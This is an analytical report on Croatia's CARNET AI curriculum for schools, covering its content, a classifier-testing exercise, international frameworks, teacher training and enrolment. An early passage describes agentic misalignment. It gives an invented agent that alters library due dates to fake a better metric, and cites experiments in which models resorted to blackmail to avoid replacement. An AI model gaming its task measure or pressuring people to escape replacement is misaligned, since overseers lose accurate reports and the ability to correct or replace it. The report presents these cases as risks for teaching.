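Pupils study AI's energy use mainly in the fourth year, along with the water that data centres consume. CARNET suggests that they look for ways to reduce an AI system's energy use and weigh quality against cost and resources. They might conclude, for instance, that a small model is good enough for sorting survey answers and that the largest one would waste electricity.

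The third-year list of risks also includes *agentska neusklađenost*, or agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts against the aims of the people it works for. For example, a school librarian might ask an agent to increase the share of books returned on time, and the agent might change the due dates in the database. The figure would improve even though the books were still missing. Readers can check a hallucination, which is a false statement, before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted before anyone checks. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic used the term "agentic misalignment" for experiments set in a fictional company, where some models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

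This is an advanced subject for school, and CARNET was quick to include it. But it appears only once, as two words at the end of a list, next to the autonomy of AI systems, and no outcome depends on it. A teacher who doesn't know the term could easily miss it. The closest topic firmly included in the outcomes is human oversight, and a lesson on that would be a good place to explain why an agent needs limits on what it can change.

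### A worked example: testing an image classifier

The fourth-year content includes numerical measures of a model's performance and types of error. CARNET does not name the measures, but the most common are accuracy, precision and recall. In an invented example, pupils at a catering school have trained a classifier to spot bruised apples. They test it on 100 photographs that they did not use in training, 20 of bruised apples and 80 of sound ones.

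| | Classifier's answer: bruised | Classifier's answer: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple is bruised | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Apple is sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The classifier makes two kinds of error. It raises eight false alarms (false positives), where a sound apple comes out as bruised, and it misses four bruised apples (false negatives). The pupils then work out the three measures:

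- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (16 + 72) / 100 = 88%.
- Precision is the share of "bruised" answers that are right: 16 / 24 = 67%.
- Recall is the share of bruised apples that the classifier finds: 16 / 20 = 80%.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide when one kind of case is rare. A program that answered "sound" for every apple would be 80% accurate without finding a single bruised one, so an accuracy of 88% is less impressive than it seems.

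The pupils can also make the classifier more cautious by lowering the score at which it answers "bruised". Suppose it then finds 19 of the 20 bruised apples but raises 20 false alarms. Recall rises to 95%, precision falls to 49% (19 / 39), and accuracy falls to 79%, below that of the useless program. The pupils can't tell from the formulas which version is better for the kitchen, so they would have to ask the cook. A cook who looks at every flagged apple anyway might still prefer the cautious version, because a false alarm takes a few seconds to check, while a missed apple may end up in a salad.

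The pupils return to the first version of the classifier and look at which apples it missed. Of the 20 bruised apples, it missed three of the five dark red ones and one of the other 15. Recall was therefore 40% for dark red apples and 93% for the rest, a difference that can't be seen in the overall figure of 80%. This could be partly chance because there were only five dark red apples, so the next step is to photograph more of them.

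The overall recall figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 apples. Its 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%.

The test photographs may also have contained a higher share of bruised apples than a normal delivery. In a delivery of 1,000 apples with 50 bruised ones, the same classifier with the same error rates would give 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms, so precision would drop to about 30%.

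The pupils' model card could then look like this:

- Purpose: to pick out apples for a cook to check. It is not suitable for deciding alone what to throw away.
- Input and output: one photograph of one apple; the answer "bruised" or "sound".
- How it works: an image classifier trained on labelled photographs that pupils took in the school kitchen.
- Test results: accuracy 88%, precision 67% and recall 80% on 100 photographs, 20 of them of bruised apples.
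- Limitations: it missed three of five bruised dark red apples; nobody has tested it in other lighting or on other fruit; expect a larger share of false alarms when few apples are bruised.
- Risks: kitchen staff may stop looking at apples that the classifier passes.

This exercise requires only fractions and a camera, and combines several of the outcomes: judging data, testing a solution, documenting its limits and keeping a person in charge. It would probably take three or four lessons, about a tenth of the year's lessons.

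### How the content compares with international frameworks

UNESCO's *AI competency framework for students* (2024) contains 12 competencies in four strands: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and AI system design. Each strand has three levels (understand, apply and create). The framework appeared after the first edition of the Croatian curriculum, but CARNET lists it among the sources for the 2026 document.

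The UNESCO and CARNET texts agree well on the human-centred strand. UNESCO's competencies in this strand cover human agency, accountability and citizenship, and CARNET's outcomes cover human oversight, personal responsibility and democratic values. In UNESCO's text, system design also starts with defining a problem and ends with testing and improvement, much as it does in Croatian third-years' projects.

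The Croatian outcomes cover less of what comes between those two stages. UNESCO expects pupils to plan the architecture of an AI system, meaning the data, algorithms and computing resources it needs, and at the highest level to create AI tools. Croatian teachers can include such work, but no outcome in the last two years requires it. The lists of concepts for those years also leave out neural networks, the technique behind nearly all the systems they mention, although the bibliography includes a classroom activity on neural networks.

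Croatia's curriculum differs from UNESCO's framework in a similar way on ethics. At UNESCO's highest level, ethics by design, pupils consider ethical questions while they build a system. The fourth-year outcome in Croatia is to write guidelines for using AI, so pupils approach ethics mainly as users and citizens. This is a reasonable choice for an elective of one hour a week, since most pupils will use AI and few will build it.

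The OECD and the European Commission published a review draft of their joint AI literacy framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, in May 2025. It has 22 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and designing AI. The OECD planned a final version for 2026, but the bibliography of CARNET's 2026 document cites the draft, consulted in September 2025.

The curriculum matches the draft more closely. Both texts have pupils evaluate AI's output, consider its use of energy and natural resources, write guidelines for its use, and describe AI without anthropomorphic language. The last of these is unusual enough in a school curriculum to suggest that CARNET drew on the draft.

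Two of the draft's competences have no outcome of their own in the last two years of Croatia's curriculum. One is dividing a problem into parts and deciding which suit a person and which suit an AI system. CARNET comes close to this by having pupils combine their own ideas with generated content, but dividing the work is not a separate aim. The other is comparing systems that follow human-written rules with systems that make predictions from data, although grade 6 pupils meet both kinds when they draw decision trees and prepare training pictures.

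Croatia's curriculum puts more emphasis on work and careers. Two of its 15 outcomes are largely about them, and the suggested activities include a practice job interview with a chatbot. This seems a sensible use of time, given the doubts some vocational pupils had in the pilot.

Matching the international frameworks on topics is fairly easy, because they are broad. The more important gap is in levels. UNESCO's three levels describe how a pupil progresses within each strand. CARNET's progression runs from year to year, and the 2026 document does not describe weak, adequate or excellent work for a given outcome. The chapter heading includes "levels of attainment", a phrase also found in the contents list of CARNET's first edition for secondary schools, but the tables under it contain only outcomes, content and recommendations. Two teachers could therefore agree that a pupil "assesses the quality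 of data" while applying very different standards.

### Will the content date?

One objection to a curriculum like this is that it will soon be out of date. Children who start grade 5 in autumn 2026 will reach the fourth year of secondary school in 2033, when teachers may consider retrieval-augmented generation obsolete.

The objection applies to some parts of the curriculum more than others. The lists of key content will become outdated faster than the outcomes, which are general and should last. People will still need to judge data, check sources and notice who is harmed by an error, whatever the systems are called. The classifier exercise would have worked ten years ago and will probably still work in ten years.

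CARNET keeps the curriculum flexible by letting teachers choose and reorder the outcomes. *AI kurikulum* (2025), which sets out principles for changing Slovakia's state curriculum, similarly recommends that state documents define requirements in general terms because AI tools and ways of teaching about them keep changing. Schools can then choose the specific content, methods and tools.

Teachers can drop an outdated topic without asking anyone, but they have to know the field to replace it with something better. Those who follow AI closely will keep their lessons current. Others will either teach the list as printed or leave out the parts they are unsure of, which are likely to be the newest, such as agents and their risks.

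Teachers' freedom to choose outcomes also makes it harder to say what pupils have learned from the course. If two third-year teachers each choose five of the eight outcomes, their classes may have only two in common. In the same elective, one class could spend most of the year building and testing a digital solution while the other debates disinformation and privacy.

In its answers to schools, CARNET has allowed further variation in what pupils learn. In September 2025 it accepted a shortened form of the course based on demonstrations and the responsible-use domain, which might suit a school with few computers but leaves out most of the practical work. Earlier that year it also let pupils join the second year of a course without having taken the first, with the teacher adapting the lessons. This helps pupils who start late, but it means the teacher can't rely on the whole group knowing the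 first year's material.

This does not fit well with CARNET's aim of a continuous path. A third-year teacher who wants to start with data quality must first find out whether the class has ever trained a model, and in a mixed group the answer may differ from pupil to pupil. A university or employer that sees the elective on a school certificate can tell even less about what the pupil has learned.

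A small common core would reduce these drawbacks without prescribing the whole course. CARNET could choose two or three outcomes a year that every group should cover, briefly describe adequate work for each, and leave the rest to the teacher. Data quality, checking generated content and human oversight would be good candidates because they depend least on current tools. If time were divided evenly among the outcomes, three would take about 13 of the 35 hours in the third year.

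## Who teaches the lessons, and how?

Teachers volunteer to teach the curriculum, and CARNET lets them choose the learning outcomes, activities and grading. What pupils get from the course therefore depends heavily on their teacher.

### From an application to a first lesson

CARNET's *Pitanja i odgovori korisnika vezano za javni poziv za sudjelovanje u projektu* (2025), a set of answers to applicants' questions, and the rules on electives imply roughly these steps:

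1. A teacher fills in an online form. Schools do not apply as institutions, and colleagues who want to share a class apply separately. Pedagogues and other specialist staff can apply too, but the school's system administrators cannot.
2. The head signs a consent form, which the teacher uploads with the application.
3. CARNET processes the application and replies within two weeks.
4. The teacher and the school choose a year group and find out how many pupils are interested. CARNET sets no minimum number, and a school can mix ages in one group or run several groups.
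5. The school enters the lessons in its annual plan and in the electronic class register under the curriculum's full name. For an elective, the school board must also approve the subject and parents must consent in writing.

Teachers apply separately, which lets CARNET send each of them training news and track who is teaching the curriculum. Those who continue the following year do not apply again.

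CARNET lets schools depart from the standard course in many ways. A school can teach fewer than 35 hours, use only parts of the text, build the course into other subjects, or run the secondary course as an extracurricular activity. It can also teach the first year of a course before the winter break and the second year after it. Schools that join BrAIn commit to two years, but a school using this last option could apparently meet that commitment within one school year.

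In its answers, CARNET mentions no penalty for a school that stops before completing the course. The school makes the commitment, not the teacher, which is awkward because many schools depend on one person. Cedefop counted 68 teachers at 53 vocational schools in the pilot, and CARNET later reported 370 educators in 240 schools, so at least 38 schools in the pilot and 110 in the later count had only one. If that teacher moves away or loses interest after the first year, the head has to persuade a colleague who didn't volunteer for the course to take it over.

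### Subjects, hours and pay

Before the pilot, CARNET's *Provedba kurikuluma “Umjetna inteligencija”* described the curriculum as meant primarily for teachers of informatics, the Croatian school subject for computing, though others could teach it. By September 2025, CARNET merely recommended informatics teachers, and its April 2026 notice invited "all interested teachers". In practice, teachers of IT, mathematics and vocational subjects give most of the lessons, according to Hina.

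An art teacher and an informatics teacher lead the groups at Vidici, a primary school, according to the school's June 2026 account of CARNET's project. They began with grades 7 and 8 in 2024/25 and added grades 5 and 6 a year later. The combination is less usual, but it makes sense for a course in which pupils both train image classifiers and argue about who owns a generated picture.

It is hard to say whether teachers get paid for the extra hour, because BrAIn has no money for lessons and any pay has to come through the school's ordinary staffing. When applicants asked whether the 35 hours count as regular workload or additional teaching, CARNET replied that extracurricular activities are part of teachers' duties, but left the calculation to the ministry's workload rules and the head. Two separate groups count as two hours, though CARNET told teachers to settle the details with their school.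 For secondary electives, it pointed to the relevant rulebook without saying how the hour would count.

If the head counts the AI class as part of the teacher's normal week, the teacher gives up something else to make room for it. Otherwise, the class is added to a full timetable. Teachers of the same course may therefore have different workloads at different schools, which could explain some of the complaints about time after the pilot.

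Preparing lessons adds to teachers' workload. CARNET had no digital teaching materials ready for the pilot and planned to produce them after the revision. It did not require teachers to make their own, but they still needed materials for their lessons.

CARNET gives participants no points towards promotion, but it issues certificates of participation on request. The responsible agencies decide whether to recognise the certificates.

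### One compulsory training session

CARNET requires people who teach the curriculum to attend at least one training session. It introduced this rule for the pilot and repeated it in September 2025. In its answers, CARNET sets no minimum length for the session and mentions no test at the end. Teachers can attend more sessions throughout the project, and so can staff who do not teach the course.

For the pilot, CARNET listed materials from four webinars and two workshops:

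| Session | Form | Main subject, judging by the title |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence: beginnings, development and future challenges | webinar | background on AI |
| The AI classroom: tools, application and teaching strategies | workshop | tools and teaching methods |
| Tools of the future: making educational content with AI | workshop | making materials |
| Unlock the power of AI: tools that make everyday life easier | webinar | everyday tools |
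| Transform your teaching: learning, teaching and administration with AI | webinar | teaching and paperwork |
| Ethical literacy in the digital age | webinar | social and ethical questions |

Judging only by their titles, four of the six sessions seem to be mostly about using AI tools in a teacher's own work. That is useful for someone who has never used a chatbot, but it is less help in explaining to a class why a model trained on red apples fails on green ones. A teacher could meet the requirement by taking only the session on teaching and administration.

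CARNET responded to the pilot teachers' requests for training and examples mainly with a series in which teachers train one another. *Public call for participation in the „Teachers for Teachers” training program* (2025) requires presenters to have taught the curriculum or to be teaching it now. All sessions are online, as webinars, panel discussions or virtual workshops. Topics include lesson ideas for particular outcomes, problems in running the course, the motivation of pupils and teachers, and teachers' insecurity. The last topic suggests that insecurity was fairly common among teachers.

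CARNET's *Teachers for Teachers* (2025) lists twelve Wednesday sessions between November 2025 and May 2026, alternating between 1 p.m. and 10 a.m. Many Croatian schools teach in two shifts, so the alternating times probably let most teachers attend about half of the sessions live. CARNET also posts recordings on its video portal, Meduza.

Peer training suits the request for examples, because a colleague who recently taught the same learning outcome can describe how long it took and where pupils got stuck. It is a weaker way to learn the technical material, since the presenter may be only a year ahead of the audience. The incentives also slightly favour presenting over teaching. Presenters receive a certificate for giving a state-level lecture, while those who teach the course get a certificate of participation if they ask for one.

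### What happens in the classroom

CARNET wants teachers to act as mentors who ask questions and guide pupils' own work, with lectures as one method among several. How teachers do this depends on the pupils' age.

Pupils in grades 5 and 6 can do much of the work through games. CARNET suggests memory cards that match terms to examples, bingo, "truth or myth" quizzes, and escape rooms where pupils sort types of data to get out. Debates start from questions that a ten-year-old can answer from experience, such as whether AI can make a mistake or whether it may do a pupil's homework. Teachers can also set an example by using an AI tool in front of the class and saying which parts of the result it generated.

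Older pupils do more projects and case studies. In the document for the last two years of secondary school, CARNET proposes studying real cases of facial recognition, automated decisions and software that detects plagiarism. Pupils would also debate how governments should regulate AI and its effects on work and democracy. In simulations, they would follow a digital product from the first problem to the final test, and pitch an idea in one minute. CARNET recommends working in teams with clearly divided roles, as on a real project.

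CARNET encourages teachers of every age group to invite outside experts. For younger pupils, it suggests child psychologists, journalists, lawyers and police officers who work on preventing cybercrime. For older pupils, it adds data scientists and suggests mentoring and work placements as well as talks. Class trips could go to a library, a media company or an automated factory.

Some of this teaching costs money or favours well-connected schools. For example, CARNET recommends microcontroller boards (small programmable circuit boards), sensors and robots for practical work, but BrAIn does not buy equipment for schools. Teachers without this equipment can still run the debates, card games and most of the data exercises.

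CARNET's announcements for the webinars describe some actual lessons. In the session of 26 November 2025, teachers were to present classes in which pupils had built a school chatbot, used AI to analyse news, and compared AI-generated solutions with their own. The eighth webinar was to include projects in which pupils explored local history and climate change with AI and drew up scenarios for the future of particular places. The tenth was to show how to make an AI picture book. CARNET selects the presenters, so these lessons are probably better than average.

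Vidici's own account is broader and mostly follows the language of the curriculum. The school mentions practical tasks, research and discussions of ethics, but does not describe a lesson. Most usefully, it adds that the programme had become part of other projects that year. This is more likely to happen when two teachers of different subjects share the work, since each can take ideas back to their own classes.

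The school chatbot project illustrates how the recommended methods fit together. In a hypothetical example, a class asks the school secretary for the most common questions, which are about bus times, absence notes and lost property. One team collects the documents with the answers, another sets up the chatbot, and a third writes 30 test questions without showing them to the builders. The chatbot gets 24 right. Of the six errors, four come from last year's bus timetable, which nobody had removed, and two are invented answers to questions the documents don't cover. The pupils replace the timetable, instruct the chatbot to refer unanswered questions to the secretary, and test again with new questions. With one lesson a week, this could easily take two months.

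### How teachers assess the work

Pupils in grades 5 and 6 normally receive no marks. CARNET notes that the chapter on assessment for these years applies only if a school formally sets up the activity as an *izborni predmet*, a type of optional subject that counts as part of a pupil's educational standard.

Secondary pupils normally receive a grade, and CARNET recommends basing it on how they worked as well as what they produced. Teachers should consider how and why pupils used AI tools, whether they checked the results, and what they contributed themselves. Teachers should explain the assessment criteria, methods and timing in advance. They should also give ungraded feedback during the year so that pupils can judge their own progress.

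This is sound advice for a subject where a pupil can generate the finished product in a minute. Suppose one team hands in a polished chatbot but cannot explain how they tested it. Another team's chatbot is clumsier, but their notes record how they found the old timetable and why two answers were invented. A teacher who graded only the result would prefer the first team, although by CARNET's criteria the second has shown more of what the course is meant to teach.

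The drawback is that a five-minute conversation with each of 15 pupils takes 75 minutes, or nearly two of the 35 lessons. Teachers can save some of that time by having pupils keep a short log, but a chatbot can write a convincing log too, so a log is easier to fake than answers to a few questions face to face.

CARNET recommends using AI-generated feedback only to support learning along the way, under the teacher's close supervision. A teacher can therefore let a chatbot comment on a draft, but should not leave the grading to it. CARNET gives this advice because AI systems used for assessment, admission or placing pupils at the right level of education count as high-risk, since they can affect fairness and equal opportunity. High-risk is a legal category in the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on those who make and use such systems.

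### Choosing the tools

The document for grades 5 and 6 ends with a list of 19 tools that were free in August 2025. Some are made for teaching how AI works. *Quick, Draw!* guesses what a pupil is drawing. In *AI for Oceans*, which is available in Croatian, pupils train a model and see how the amount and quality of data affect its results. In *Teachable Machine*, they can train their own image or sound classifier. Others are general products, such as the design program Canva and the AI search tool Perplexity.

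In its heading, CARNET called this list "recommendations" for tools suited to pupils' age. It was more cautious in April 2026 with its separate *Informative Overview of AI Learning and Teaching Tools*, which it presents as a general orientation and not an official endorsement.

The disclaimer is reasonable, because a company can change its prices or privacy terms at any time, but it leaves the checking to each teacher. In the 2026 secondary document, CARNET tells teachers to study a tool's features, terms of use, and security and privacy settings before using it in class. This might take half an hour per tool, or five hours a year for a teacher who uses ten.

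Age limits are one reason the checking is necessary. Before the pilot, CARNET recommended starting in grade 7, partly because many digital tools have a minimum age of 12 or 13. The later list is for children as young as ten, and it has notes on registration or consent for three tools but none for Perplexity or the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. A grade 5 teacher who relied on the heading could have a class use a service that its pupils are too young for.

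CARNET could vet perhaps five tools each summer and publish their age limits, data terms and consent requirements, without having to endorse them as the best available. Hundreds of teachers would then no longer have to repeat this work.

Cost further limits the choice of tools. CARNET has offered schools licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, but these are for staff. There are no plans for other paid tools in the project apart from a recommendation system still in development, so pupils mostly depend on free versions.

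### The dispute over preparation

Lorena Barić of CroAI put the preparation of teachers ahead of the curriculum's content. She told Hina that AI involves ethics, social effects, logical thinking and creative use as well as programming. Teachers therefore need broad preparation. She argued that one well-trained teacher can influence dozens of pupils a year and encourage a whole school. CroAI is a partner in BrAIn, so Barić was pointing to a weakness in a project her own association helps to run.

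Teachers have mostly agreed with her, both in the pilot and outside it. The project's research on wellbeing found a similar need among teachers in general. According to Dobrić, they use AI tools less often than other digital technology, mostly to prepare lessons, and ask for more training, better access to tools and clear guidelines. Teachers at a primary school in Trilj reached the same conclusion from their work with gifted pupils. In an article for the school, OŠ Trilj (2026), they reject the fear that AI will replace teachers or stop children from thinking, but add that it helps pupils only if the teacher knows how to use it, and can otherwise do harm.

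Barić's argument is stronger for AI than it would be for mathematics because of how the curriculum is designed. A maths teacher who understands a topic poorly can rely on a textbook, a fixed syllabus and years of training, while an AI teacher may have only a list of undefined terms and one webinar. The AI teacher can also skip the difficult parts without anyone noticing.

Still, teachers can prepare for these lessons without a computing degree. An art or language teacher may lead a better discussion of deepfakes than a programmer would, and the leader of the group that wrote the curriculum is a teacher of English and German. Fairly few topics need technical knowledge: how a model learns from data, how to test it, and why it fails. A half-day workshop in which teachers trained and tested a small classifier would cover much of this.

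Content and preparation also overlap more than the argument suggests. Adding to the content a definition of each technical term, two or three fully worked lessons per outcome, and examples of good and weak pupil work would make a poorly prepared teacher considerably better prepared. Teachers could use this material at any time, without a place on a course.

Barić's figure of dozens of pupils per teacher is probably right only if it includes the teacher's other classes. If the ministry's 5,455 pupils and CARNET's 370 educators are from the same year, each educator has on average about 15 pupils in the AI elective. A well-trained teacher would then reach pupils slowly through the elective alone, and faster by also using the material in ordinary lessons, as CARNET allows.

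The need for training has grown since these complaints. The twelve webinars ended in May 2026, more than three months before the release of the document for the third and fourth years, which covers agents, synthetic data and measures of model performance. CARNET's one-session rule applied equally to teachers running a card game in grade 5 and those preparing final-year pupils to test a model.

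## How many schools and pupils does it reach?

In early 2026, about 5,500 pupils at about 240 schools were taking the lessons. That was roughly 18% of Croatia's schools but only about 2% of its pupils from grade 5 up.

### The published counts

Several sets of figures are in circulation. They differ in date, and two of them cover only vocational schools.

| Source | Period | Schools | Pupils | Teachers |
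|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedefop, October 2025 | 2024/25 | 53 (vocational only) | 1,018 | 68 |
| Dobrić | 2025/26 | 60 (vocational only) | 1,555 | 110 |
| Ministry, in Hina, February 2026 | 2025/26 | 240 (147 primary, 93 secondary) | 5,455 | not given |
| Croatia's note to the Council of the European Union, May 2026 | "pilot phase" | 240 | nearly 5,200 | over 400 |
| CARNET, on the EU's skills platform | undated | 240 | not given | 370 |
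| Poslovni dnevnik, September 2026 | 2025/26 | 205 (121 primary, 84 secondary) | not given | not given |

The ministry's count is the most useful because it covers both schools and pupils and splits the schools by level. Croatia's note to the Council gives the same number of schools but about 5% fewer pupils. A later count could well be lower because primary pupils can leave an extracurricular activity during the year, but the two totals may also come from different lists.

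The drop from 240 schools in February to 205 in September is harder to explain, because both figures appear to cover the same school year. The September count has 26 fewer primary schools and nine fewer secondary schools. Neither the ministry nor CARNET is known to have given a reason for the difference.

One likely reason is that joining the project is separate from teaching the course. CARNET's *Pitanja i odgovori korisnika vezano za javni poziv* (2025) states that school staff may take part in BrAIn without giving the lessons. The February total may therefore include schools that had signed up but had no class, although Hina reported that all 240 were delivering the curriculum. Some schools may also have started in the autumn and stopped.

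Bug.hr reported on the same day in September that 121 primary and 84 secondary schools, 205 in total, had taught the curriculum "so far". If that wording is right, 205 is a running total, and at least 35 of the 240 schools had never taught the course. Otherwise, 240 could be the running total since 2024 and 205 the figure for one year.

Only the vocational figures show a trend. Between the pilot year and 2025/26, the number of vocational schools rose by 13% and the number of their pupils by 53%. Most of the growth in pupils came from an increase in the average number per school, from 19 to 26.

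No enrolment figures for autumn 2026 had appeared by early December. The authorities should be able to produce them from the electronic class register and the school curricula due at the ministry by 15 October.

### From counts to shares

The Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *Srednje škole, kraj šk. g. 2024./2025. i početak šk. g. 2025./2026* (2026) lists 449 secondary schools with 149,457 regular pupils at the start of 2025/26. The bureau's *Basic Schools, End of 2024/2025 School Year* (2026) lists 891 primary schools at the end of 2024/25, and 148,912 regular pupils in grades 5 to 8 the following autumn.

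| | Schools in February count | All schools | Share | Share using September count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 147 | 891 | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Secondary | 93 | 449 | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Both | 240 | 1,340 | 17.9% | 15.3% |

The bureau's tables also include a total of 775 secondary schools, but for that total the bureau counts a grammar programme and a vocational programme in the same school as two schools. Dividing 93 by 775 would therefore give a misleadingly low 12%.

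The ministry has published only a combined total of 5,455 primary and secondary pupils, or about 23 per school. That is 1.8% of all pupils in grades 5 to 8 and secondary school, or 2.4% excluding the secondary years that the curriculum did not yet cover. The share must be below 3.7% in grades 5 to 8 and below 3.6% in secondary school, because those would be the shares if all 5,455 pupils were at one level.

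Dobrić's figures for vocational schools can be used to estimate roughly how many participants are in primary and secondary schools. The 1,555 vocational pupils she reports are about 1.5% of all pupils in ordinary vocational schools, or 2.8% of those in the second and third years. If the other 33 secondary schools in the ministry's count had as many participants on average as the vocational schools, the programme would have about 2,400 secondary pupils (1.6% of all secondary pupils) and 3,050 primary pupils (2.0% of pupils in grades 5 to 8). This assumes that her figures and the ministry's describe the same schools at about the same time.

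The overall share is small mainly because most pupils at participating schools do not take the course. An average Croatian school has about 223 pupils in these grades, so 23 participants per school are about a tenth of them. The proportion is lower if participating schools are larger than average. Even if every school in the country offered the lessons and attracted as many pupils as the present ones do, only about 30,500 pupils, or about one in ten, would take them.

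The autumn 2026 expansion will allow more pupils to take the course, but it is much less certain to increase the number who do. Based on 2025/26 enrolment, including the first and fourth years of secondary school adds about 69,000 pupils to the 79,000 already covered. Relatively few of the added pupils are in three-year trades. The bureau counted 9,489 third-year pupils in industrial and craft schools and 198 in the fourth year.

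### Who is likely to miss out?

Small schools are at a disadvantage because an optional group needs enough volunteers. In Lika-Senj, a thinly populated county, the bureau counted 1,501 pupils in grades 5 to 8 and 43 school sites, an average of 35 pupils per site, compared with 197 in Zagreb. A group of ten would need more than a quarter of the pupils in these grades at the average Lika-Senj site, but only about one in twenty in Zagreb. Some of the smallest sites may have no pupils in these grades, so this comparison may exaggerate the difference somewhat.

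CARNET sets no minimum group size, so a village school could run the lessons for five pupils. It would still need a willing teacher, who is harder to find on a small staff.

Equipment probably matters less than it would have ten years ago. According to Cedefop, CARNET's earlier e-Schools programme aimed to reach all publicly financed primary and secondary schools, so schools should at least have started with similar equipment. But computers wear out, and BrAIn does not replace them. A class can discuss deepfakes with one screen, but pupils training an image classifier in pairs need a working computer for each pair.

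A full timetable can also make it harder for pupils to take an AI elective. The bureau's language figures suggest that nearly half of pupils in grades 5 to 8 learn a second foreign language, and 18,550 children attend a music or dance school alongside their ordinary primary school. In the last year of grammar school, an AI elective competes for time with preparation for the state matura. Pupils who live far from school may also miss the last convenient bus if they stay for the lesson.

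The pupils least drawn to technology are probably the hardest to reach, because the course has "artificial intelligence" in its name and informatics teachers often run it. Some of these pupils may need it most. Pupils who already train models at home will eventually learn about false alarms without the course, but those who trust whatever a chatbot writes have little reason to sign up to learn how to check it. The ministry and CARNET have not published participation by sex, school marks or family background, so the size of this effect is unknown.

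Vocational pupils, however, do not seem to be left out as a group. Dobrić's 60 vocational schools would be about 65% of the secondary schools in the ministry's count, and vocational pupils are 68% of all secondary pupils. The comparison is rough because some schools teach both grammar and vocational programmes.

### The "AI gap"

Lorena Barić of CroAI warned of an "AI gap", mainly between schools with different equipment and locations. She told Hina that the state, schools, companies and associations could avoid it only by acting together.

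Another of BrAIn's stated aims is to reduce regional disparities. Without participation figures by county, it is impossible to judge whether the curriculum is doing this. CARNET could answer much of this question by publishing a list of participating schools with the number of pupils at each.

CroAI has since published a free digital handbook for teachers. Bug.hr's *Praktični vodič za nastavnike* describes its 28 chapters, 88 ready-made prompts, examples from Croatian schools and instructions on which data never to enter into an AI tool. Teachers anywhere in Croatia, including the islands, can download it. However, it is mainly a guide to using AI in teaching, and it cannot make up for a shortage of teachers or time.

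The enrolment figures point to a second gap, between pupils at the same school. Better equipment and training would help more schools offer the course, but would do little for the roughly 90% of pupils who don't take it at schools that already offer it. Barić said that basic AI literacy should become part of general education and that AI education should not be an add-on, which is difficult to reconcile with an optional course.

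### An elective, a part of informatics, or a topic for every subject?

How serious these gaps are depends on what the lessons are for. An elective that attracts 2% of pupils may be doing well if AI is a specialist interest, like robotics or a third language, but it misses 98% of pupils if every citizen needs some of this knowledge. CARNET's argument that children already use AI and should not learn about it by chance supports the second view.

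Informatics is the obvious place for compulsory AI lessons because it is already compulsory in grades 5 and 6, which had about 73,000 pupils at the start of 2025/26. It is optional in grades 7 and 8. Stojaković and Kuzmanović Ivičić (2025), in *UI alati u nastavi Informatike*, call it the natural starting point for bringing AI into schools. They match AI tools to existing outcomes in the informatics curriculum. For example, pupils could train a model in *Teachable Machine* as part of a grade 8 outcome on applying computational thinking to other subjects. They conclude that doing this well would require additions to the informatics curriculum or a new one.

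If all 5,455 pupils had their full 35 lessons, they would receive about 191,000 pupil-lessons a year. Spread over everyone in grade 5, the same total would come to about five lessons each. That is enough time to train a small classifier, see it fail and practise checking a chatbot's answers, but not to design a digital solution to a local problem and test it over several weeks.

Adding the five AI lessons to informatics would mean replacing something else, such as programming or spreadsheets, and the minister would have to change the curriculum. Pupils might also learn to operate tools without understanding them. Most of the tools that Stojaković and Kuzmanović Ivičić list produce pictures, presentations, videos, charts or code, and pupils could use a dozen of them and still not know why a model gives false answers.

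The third option is to teach about AI in every subject. A history class could check an AI-generated account of a battle against a document from the time, and a biology class could ask why a plant-recognition app confuses two species. This would reach every pupil without adding an extra hour of lessons, and CARNET already allows it. It also fits Barić's point that AI is interdisciplinary.

The difficulty with sharing the topic among all teachers is their number. Croatia's primary and secondary schools employ the equivalent of about 51,000 full-time teachers, while some 370 to 400 teach the present course. According to CARNET's figures on the EU's skills platform, the "Teachers for Teachers" webinars had 2,028 participants, some of whom may have attended more than once. Each teacher could also easily assume that a colleague has covered the topic. The technical basics would be the most likely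 to be left out, since few history teachers will choose to explain how a model learns from data.

The elective's main strength is that its teachers and pupils want to take part. A volunteer teacher with interested pupils and 35 lessons can try things that a compulsory course could not, and other schools can copy what works. Making the whole curriculum compulsory now would also require every pupil in the country to study the parts that nobody had tested in class before publication.

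The best arrangement is probably a short compulsory unit in informatics, with the elective for pupils who want more. The unit would cover how a model learns from data, why it makes mistakes and how to check its answers. Teachers of the elective could then start from a known level, which they can't do now. Secondary schools would need a separate solution, because the amount of informatics in vocational programmes varies so much.

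The ministry's plans go partly in this direction. According to Stojaković and Kuzmanović Ivičić, it has proposed a new subject called Information and Digital Competences (*Informacijske i digitalne kompetencije*), in which pupils would learn what AI can do, how to use it and what ethical limits apply. The subject would be part of the whole-day school, an experimental programme that began at 50 primary schools in 2023/24 and extends the school day with additional activities. The plan in 2025 was to introduce the whole-day model in all primary schools from 2027.

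If the new subject is compulsory and introduced on schedule, it would close far more of the gap in primary schools than recruiting more schools for CARNET's course. The extracurricular lessons for grades 5 to 8 might then overlap with it and need rewriting as a follow-up. Pupils already in secondary school in 2027 would not benefit.

### When the EU money ends in 2029

The end of BrAIn need not close any classes, because the lessons already depend on ordinary school staffing and not on project money.

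The staffing cost is small. If each of the 370 educators teaches one group, they give 370 lessons a week, equal to about 17 full-time posts at 22 lessons each. Offering the course on the same scale at every school would take about 94 full-time posts, or 0.2% of the country's teaching staff. Heads would still have to find suitable people, but the wage bill alone is not a strong reason to keep the programme small.

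The project pays for support. CARNET had held 27 of 70 planned educational activities on AI when it reported to the EU platform, and it also has to supply digital teaching materials and keep the text up to date. Without a successor to BrAIn, a teacher in 2031 could be working from a document written in 2026 and recorded webinars about tools that no longer exist. This would most affect schools whose teachers cannot update the material themselves.

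Support for the curriculum will also have to compete for money with BrAIn's other products. Croatia told the Council that it was building a small AI data centre to keep schools' data and AI models in the country, and that it planned to extend its virtual learning assistant to the full curriculum. Both will have running costs after 2029. Paying a few authors to revise a text every two years would be much cheaper, but it is also easier to postpone, because an outdated curriculum causes no visible disruption.

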